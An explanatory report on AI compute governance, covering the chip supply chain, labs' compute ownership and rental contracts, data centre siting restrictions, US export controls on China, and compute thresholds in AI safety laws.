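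The most advanced chips require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that this technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A newcomer might be quicker, knowing that it can be done, but ASML is still probably the hardest company in the chain to replace. If it stopped selling machines, the effect would be delayed, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they have for as long as they could maintain them. Some analysts also think that older machines can produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently, a possibility that matters for China's separate chip industry.

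High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix earned about 50% of the revenue from this memory, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) These shares change quickly. SK hynix had 58% a quarter earlier, and *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter.

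A buyer can replace one of the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory with another, if the other has memory to spare. Epoch AI thinks this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025. Kim (2026) reports in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”* that Micron expects the memory shortage to last beyond 2027. Micron's new factory in Taiwan will not ship anything until the middle of that year. CXMT, a Chinese company, may become a fourth supplier. It had 7% of the broader market for computer memory in the second quarter, and analysts quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) are watching how much it will invest in high-bandwidth memory.

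The finished memory usually goes to TSMC, which packages it together with the processor. TSMC therefore controls two steps in the chain.

No government has authority over the whole chain. The United States has Nvidia, Micron and the largest cloud companies, but it relies on the governments of the Netherlands to control ASML, South Korea to control SK hynix and Samsung, and Taiwan to control TSMC. Any of these four governments could cause a severe shortage, but none could soon build the whole chain at home.

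### Owners and users

At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Ownership says little about which laboratory has the most to work with, because Google rents out much of its capacity and both companies use a lot of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend content. Epoch AI estimated how much five leading laboratories used in December 2025:

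| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

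The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than the one for Anthropic. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's published total power capacity into a number of chips, and a separate calculation from reported cloud spending gives nearly the same number, 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the Anthropic estimate a larger margin of error.

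Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the total. If their combined share started at a fifth and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years. Well before that, they would run out of capacity to take over from other users, and could expand only as fast as TSMC and the memory makers do. They would then depend on the chipmakers even more than they do now.

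Renting on this scale means committing money years ahead. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The table, based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), shows five of its largest contracts.

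| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161 billion | No, except after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
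| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a serious breach or for undelivered capacity |

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon their minimum payments even if it doesn't use the chips, for example because demand for its models has fallen.

### Who can refuse whom

SpaceX has the clearest power to cut off a competitor. Since May 2026 it has rented computing capacity at its Colossus sites in Memphis to Anthropic, while its own AI division develops the rival Grok models. Elon Musk said that SpaceX had asked for a short contract and "might need it back at some point", according to The Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. In June, SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily find other customers because computing capacity was scarce, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). The companies have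 since revised their agreements, and either company can now leave one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. PitchBook made that estimate when Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. The rent should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, so a move would probably cost more now.

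SpaceX would also lose revenue if the deal ended. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. During a shortage of computing capacity, SpaceX could soon replace that income, so the 90-day clause would favour it. In a glut it might not be able to, and Anthropic could then use the same clause to threaten to leave unless it got a lower price.

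Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, rent it chips and sell competing models. Their cloud marketplaces also handled 47% of its sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that these conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute". But if Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would damage its own investment, lose a source of sales and leave a lot of its chips idle. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, Anthropic used about 58% of the capacity of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025.

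Dependence like this makes a complete cut-off unlikely, but suppliers can still apply pressure in smaller ways. A supplier short of chips has to decide who gets them first, and it can favour its own laboratory or charge a rival more. Reuters notes that the cloud companies can see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and this information could influence these decisions.

A developer can protect itself against losing a cloud company by renting from several. Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD chips, so it could survive the loss of any one cloud company, though probably with less capacity for a while. But TSMC makes all four kinds of chip, so renting from several companies does little to reduce Anthropic's dependence on TSMC. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that TSMC has become increasingly open about its bargaining power. However,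 high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so refusing to supply Nvidia would cost it a great deal of money. It would also give every other customer a reason to help Samsung catch up.

A government can threaten to cut off supply more credibly than a single supplier can. It can order every supplier in its jurisdiction to refuse the same customer, so the customer can't simply switch, and the government doesn't depend on the sales for its income. Cutting off supply still reduces exports, strains alliances, and gives the target a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

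### Electricity and land

Data centres also need permission to build and a connection to the grid, which gives towns, states and electricity companies some control over them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) attributes the opposition to rising electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and traces much of it to the campaign against xAI's site in Memphis.

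Most of the measures stop short of a ban. The most common kind limits a site's electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts. After allowing for cooling and other overheads, a 25-megawatt data centre could hold roughly 20,000 to 26,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were as efficient as those at Stargate's Abilene site. That is too few for a frontier campus, but more than the 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

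Local opposition has delayed very little so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis audit from before the November votes, which found that more than 300 local moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects. Those projects total 2.3 gigawatts, while the US was due to add 38 gigawatts in 2027. A moratorium usually blocks only new applications, so it does not affect approved sites. Developers can also go elsewhere. SpaceX's planned site in Brownsville, Texas, is on land that the city had removed from its limits.

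States can do more than towns. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered officials to withhold permits from very large AI data centres until they pass an environmental and economic review, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026). Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* calculates that after the November elections, nine states with 41% of planned US data centre capacity had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause.

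Even these pauses may have a modest effect. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that the US will add 121 gigawatts of data centre capacity from 2027 to 2030, only 16% of which still needs approval. Rystad expects a new pause in Texas to delay about 3 gigawatts if the pause ends by September 2027. If pauses lasted another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts.

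Rystad expects the terms for connecting to the grid to matter more in the long run. From January, Virginia will require large users to sign up for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in security per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. Rules like this mainly discourage speculative projects. A company with Google's income can afford to comply, so the rules may leave the largest owners with an even bigger share.

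Towns and states thus have a quite different kind of control from a cloud company's. SpaceX can take existing chips away from a customer with 90 days' notice. A town can usually only block or delay new construction, which mainly moves the project elsewhere if the developer finds another site.

### The argument for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should pay particular attention to compute because it has four properties that other ingredients of AI mostly lack. Large amounts of it are detectable, its owners can exclude others from using it, it is measurable, and few companies supply it. Any of these factual claims could turn out to be false.

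It is hard to hide a data centre campus that draws a gigawatt and needs chillers large enough to appear in satellite images. Smaller sites are easier to miss, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building. Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing, so an inspector still needs information from the operator to learn whether they are training a model, answering customers' questions or recommending videos.

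Only one person can use a given amount of computing power at a time, and whoever has the chips can switch them off or disconnect them. This is the case for calling computing power excludable, but it means that whoever has the chips decides who can use them. A government can block the sale of a chip. Once the chip is sold, the government needs the new owner's cooperation or some way to control the chip remotely, and it may have neither if the chip is abroad.

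Compute can be measured if the owner cooperates and the measure suits the purpose. Anyone with access to a data centre can count its chips and look up their specifications, but outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, although Google presumably knows the true figure. A total in H100-equivalents can also mislead because it leaves out memory, which matters a lot for running agents.

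The supply of AI chips has remained concentrated since 2024. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking has reached a record, and ASML still has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet machines. But Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that this concentration could decline, and government pressure may speed up the decline. Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because of US restrictions, already accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

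Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Data, algorithms and weights are information, so someone can copy them without taking them from the owner, who may never notice, and the copy works just as well. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, a method of encrypting messages, and failed. Copyright and trade secret laws offer some protection but work poorly across borders. Skilled people are harder to copy, but their abilities are difficult to measure, and a free country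 can't control where they work or what they think about.

Trained models rate high for concentration because few companies can make the best ones. This concentration helps a government control the models only while their weights stay private. Once a company publishes the weights or a thief posts them online, anyone can download and share them.

Sastry and colleagues argue that if the four claims hold, governments could use them in three ways. The first is to gain visibility, by requiring cloud companies and developers to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of AI chips. This is the least demanding of the three because officials only need to find and count chips, not take them away. Epoch AI already does some of this using public information, without any legal powers.

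They could also influence allocation, meaning who gets compute and for what. A government might subsidise chips for academic researchers, favour projects that defend against dangerous uses of AI, or slow down the whole field by limiting supply. This depends on being able to refuse customers, and on having so few suppliers that those customers can't buy elsewhere.

Enforcement is the most ambitious use of this leverage. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that can connect to only a limited number of other chips, chips that someone can disable remotely, and systems that allow a risky training run only if several parties approve it. These measures would require control over chips already in use, and some of the technology still needs basic research. They would also give a lot of power to whoever held the controls.

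This argument holds only if the AI systems governments most want to control need a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues recognise that some small, specialised models might also be dangerous, but they recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy. As better algorithms and chips make a given level of ability cheaper to reach, more systems will escape regulation under this approach. Lowering the compute threshold for regulation would cover some of those systems, but it would also cover many more data centres that are harder to find and have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

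## What have export controls on chips achieved?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By one estimate, China has about an eighth of the world's AI compute, and its chips are years behind Nvidia's. Yet its best models trail the best American ones by only a few months on general benchmarks. Supporters of the controls emphasize the chip shortage, while people who want to loosen them emphasize how small the gap between the models is.

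### How the rules changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Companies need a licence from BIS to send certain chips to certain countries, and BIS normally presumes that it will refuse licences to send the best chips to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which gives the US government a say in whom TSMC supplies.

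The October 2022 rule covered equipment for making advanced chips, as well as chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. But it applied only to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions of two of its chips that exchanged data more slowly but did arithmetic almost as fast, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the following year.

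BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the rule replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density (a chip's arithmetic performance relative to its size) and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

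Nvidia then designed the H20. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance, but its very fast memory makes it well suited to running models. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s. Together they have the arithmetic performance of only 224,000 H100s, but that comparison leaves out memory.

In December 2024, BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). This rule attracted less attention than the controls on finished chips, but it may have done more to hold back Chinese chipmakers.

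The most ambitious rule was never enforced. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of advanced closed models. It would also have divided countries into three tiers, with the easiest access for close allies, national quotas for most other countries, and China still in the most restricted tier. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

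US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. The government halted sales in April, and Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion loss. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the government let sales resume. China's government then refused to allow imports of the chip.

In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. BIS (2026) changed its rules in January to consider applications case by case for chips up to about a third faster than the H200, if their memory is also below a set speed. The conditions in the Federal Register include that a seller may ship to China at most half as many of a chip as it ships to American customers, and that Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. But orders for the H200 were still in what ChinaTalk called regulatory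 limbo when it made its estimate.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them in another country. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

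BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this loophole. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the site gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these as Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Companies based elsewhere also count if their ultimate parent company is based in one of these countries.

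TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

- TPP of one H100 = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832
- H100s needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Exceeding the threshold takes fewer of the newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or four racks of its GB300s, would be enough.

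The limit is strict for training and looser for running models. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s, which stay below the threshold, would need about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. But four racks of GB200s, also below the threshold, could run a model the size of Kimi K2.6 and answer short questions from about 14 million people, at the efficiency Epoch AI estimated. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for a substantial chat service without triggering the new control, though far fewer than they would need for long agent tasks.

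A data centre company can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among several buildings that it runs as one system, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together, even if they share work only over a digital network. It seems a Chinese customer could still avoid the threshold by renting slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected providers. That would be awkward for a single large training run, since linking the sites would bring them under the rule, but it could work for separate experiments or for serving users.

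A supplier selling chips to a foreign data centre should obtain evidence that the data centre has checked who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before the sale. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer from an unlisted country is training models for a Chinese company.

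These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount, it needs a licence for chips it already has. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS will consider each application individually, so some of these arrangements may be allowed to continue.

The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, which online shops and social media companies run on a large scale. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by saying that operators of recommendation systems need a licence after 90 days.

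The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks too many chips sent there end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia fairly freely, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. Other parts of the rule make it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured in foreign factories.

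The new control applies to exports, so, as National Law Review points out, its text doesn't cover chips in American data centres. This still leaves a large gap, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent a cluster in Malaysia might try to rent one in Texas.

The rule may also face legal challenges. BIS now says its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury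 and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

### How much compute China has

The November rule is too new to have had a measurable effect. The best evidence about the earlier rules is ChinaTalk's estimate of where China's compute comes from.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
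| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run Chinese models, came to nearly the same total. A reader of the article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in the first three rows of the table.

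If these figures are right, the controls have been leaky. About two-thirds of China's computing power comes from foreign chips, and Chinese companies may have smuggled in about as much as they bought legally. The largest source was one that most companies understood the rules to allow.

An engineer in Beijing can start and monitor a training run on rented chips over an ordinary connection, so the delay in sending data between China and the data centres seems unlikely to rule out large runs. ChinaTalk cites this delay in doubting that rented chips are much use for such runs, but it matters more whether the chips are in one cluster. ChinaTalk is most uncertain about a cluster that Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance have in Johor, Malaysia. If BIS refuses licences for sites like this, the November rule could affect training more than ChinaTalk's comment suggests.

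### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The think tank CNAS estimated that they moved 140,000 in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 is 312,000 H100-equivalents, based on a simulation that draws 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the unknowns. A single news story can change the result. The median was 240,000 before ChinaTalk took account of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

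Trade statistics provide a way to estimate smuggling without relying on known cases. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. At $40,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, that sum would buy 80,000 chips, equivalent to around 200,000 H100s. That would make Malaysia a major smuggling route, but not necessarily the only one.

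It can be hard to tell chip smuggling from legal rental. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, became one of Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia chips within about three years and placed them in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to CNN reporting summarised in The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole?*. American and Singaporean officials are investigating whether some of its chips reached China illegally. Megaspeed denies this and has hired a law firm to count its chips. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them remotely, Megaspeed may have been doing what many lawyers thought the rules allowed.

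In November 2026 Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected of working for China. AP could not independently confirm reports about his relationships (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*), China denies having tried to entrap him, and the spying allegation remains unproven. The chip investigation matters more for judging export controls, because a company could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips before officials knew where they all were.

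Smuggled chips are also worth somewhat less than legal ones. Nvidia won't repair them, which is a serious problem in a large cluster.

### Huawei's shortage of memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

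Export controls limit Huawei's AI chips in two ways. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of it before the December 2024 rule took effect, but Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use a slower type, which makes them less suitable for generating replies.

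Some of Huawei's earlier output also depended on foreign factories. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's rapid growth in those years therefore overstates what China can manufacture by itself. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

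The effect is visible at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the campus's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 5.5% of that of Colossus 2 in Memphis. A building due to open in late December should raise this to 104,000, or 7%. The campus already uses 14% as much power as Colossus 2, so it gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt.

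Horinger is small compared with the largest American sites, but it has five times the capacity that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. In theory, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than three months, even at 40% of its peak speed, but Huawei's software makes this harder. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Better software could make the same chips much more useful, and no export control would stop Huawei from improving it.

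China's position should improve later in the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese factories produce for Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least eight times the present capacity of Colossus 2. China could remain far behind the frontier and still have enough chips to repeat any training run whose compute has been publicly estimated so far.

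### Would China have had more compute without the controls?

In response to the H200 decision, McGuire, a China expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Huawei's weakness shows the controls are working and should remain. He calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would equal about three million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire stock.

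This argument depends on how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Before them, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If China bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would gain about 4.6 million H100-equivalents that year, over five times what Huawei will make. That estimate is probably too high. Chinese cloud companies spend about a seventh as much on AI data centres as American ones do, although McGuire thinks this is mainly because they can't get the chips. Some of the sales would also replace chips that Chinese companies now smuggle or rent. Still, China would almost certainly have a good deal more compute now if sales had been unrestricted.

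It is less clear how much better China's models would be without the controls. If open sales had given Chinese developers two and a half times as much compute, and algorithms get three to ten times as efficient each year, the extra compute would be worth about five to ten months of algorithmic progress. That is more than the current lag of the best open-weight models. The calculation probably exaggerates how much a shortage of compute holds back a follower, since it implies that China would be ahead without the controls.

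Benchmarks measure the quality of one model's answers, which leaves out a large part of what chips are used for. A country with few chips can run fewer experiments and fewer AI agents, however good its best model is. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. The controls may therefore have limited the amount of AI China can use more than they have limited the quality of its best models.

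Most of the Chinese models that critics often cite as proof that the controls have failed were trained on American chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. Good Chinese models are evidence that enough chips got through, by legal sale, smuggling or rental, but they don't show that China could do as well with only its own chips. Blablová and Rahman concluded in July 2025 that the controls had made frontier training much more expensive for Chinese developers but had not prevented it.

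Another objection is that the controls help Huawei by removing its competitor. Huang, who stood to gain sales, argued that the United States should want Chinese developers to use American technology, and called it naive to underestimate Huawei. The US commerce secretary made a similar case for selling China inferior chips, according to Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to 50%, from about 90% before the controls. According to Epoch AI, this could help Huawei over time, because developers who have to use its chips find faults in the software, and Huawei's fixes make the chips more attractive to the next developer.

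This argument holds only if Chinese self-reliance is advancing faster than it would have without the controls. China's government named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, and it rejected the H20 chip when the United States offered it. McGuire thinks the refusal was a bargaining tactic, but it is also consistent with the government wanting Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Either way, selling American chips would not necessarily have kept Chinese companies dependent on them.

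Extra demand can't help Huawei much for now, because it lacks the memory to make more good chips. Demand could help more by 2028, when the memory shortage should ease. Controls on finished chips therefore need to be judged separately from controls on chipmaking machines and memory. Controls on machines and memory limit Chinese production directly, and the United States could keep them while selling China more finished chips. Those sales would weaken Huawei's position in its home market, but they would give Chinese developers the compute they need most while Huawei is least able to supply it.

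## Can a law pick out powerful models by the compute used to train them?

Export controls restrict who can have compute, while the European Union and several US states use compute to decide which developers must follow safety rules. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which developers are legally required to report, test or publish something. Developers may still use as much compute as they like. A threshold works only if the models that take the most compute to train are also the ones that most need watching, and that link has weakened since the first of these rules appeared in 2023.

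### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these models have too many uses for officials to write a precise list of the abilities that matter for regulation. The Commission instead uses training compute, which combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It calls compute an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable one at present.

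Developers also know roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips, but they can't test a model until it exists. A large company would also find it hard to hide a big run, since its engineers or cloud supplier could disclose it and its electricity bills could provide evidence of it.

A high threshold spares small developers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, so no developer would reach that scale by accident. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that such thresholds appeal to regulators because they can regulate a handful of models and leave the great majority alone.

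### What each law requires

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but three states have since adopted the same threshold.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10^26 FLOP | None | Reports to the federal government |
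| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency reports; published safety frameworks for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
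| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | 10^26 FLOP | Same | Similar, with yearly independent audits of large developers |

The EU's rule is the strictest. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, so the notice may be due before training begins. The law then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to assess and reduce that risk for as long as the model is in use. The Commission planned to enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

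The state laws mostly require disclosure. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, anyone who releases a model above the threshold must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments, but only if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Smaller developers of models above the threshold still have to report serious incidents, but the clause on fines covers only large developers.

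California's law has the same two levels. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they have complied, including with their own frameworks.

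### How developers count

The EU lets developers estimate training compute in either of two ways. They can multiply 6 FLOP by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, or multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reached. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one.

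Deciding which computation belongs in the total is harder. The European Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributed to the model's abilities. That includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating private training data, even examples the developer threw away. The rule excludes evaluations, failed experiments and training any separate model that scores the main model's answers. Experiments take up most of a laboratory's research computing, so excluding them makes a big difference.

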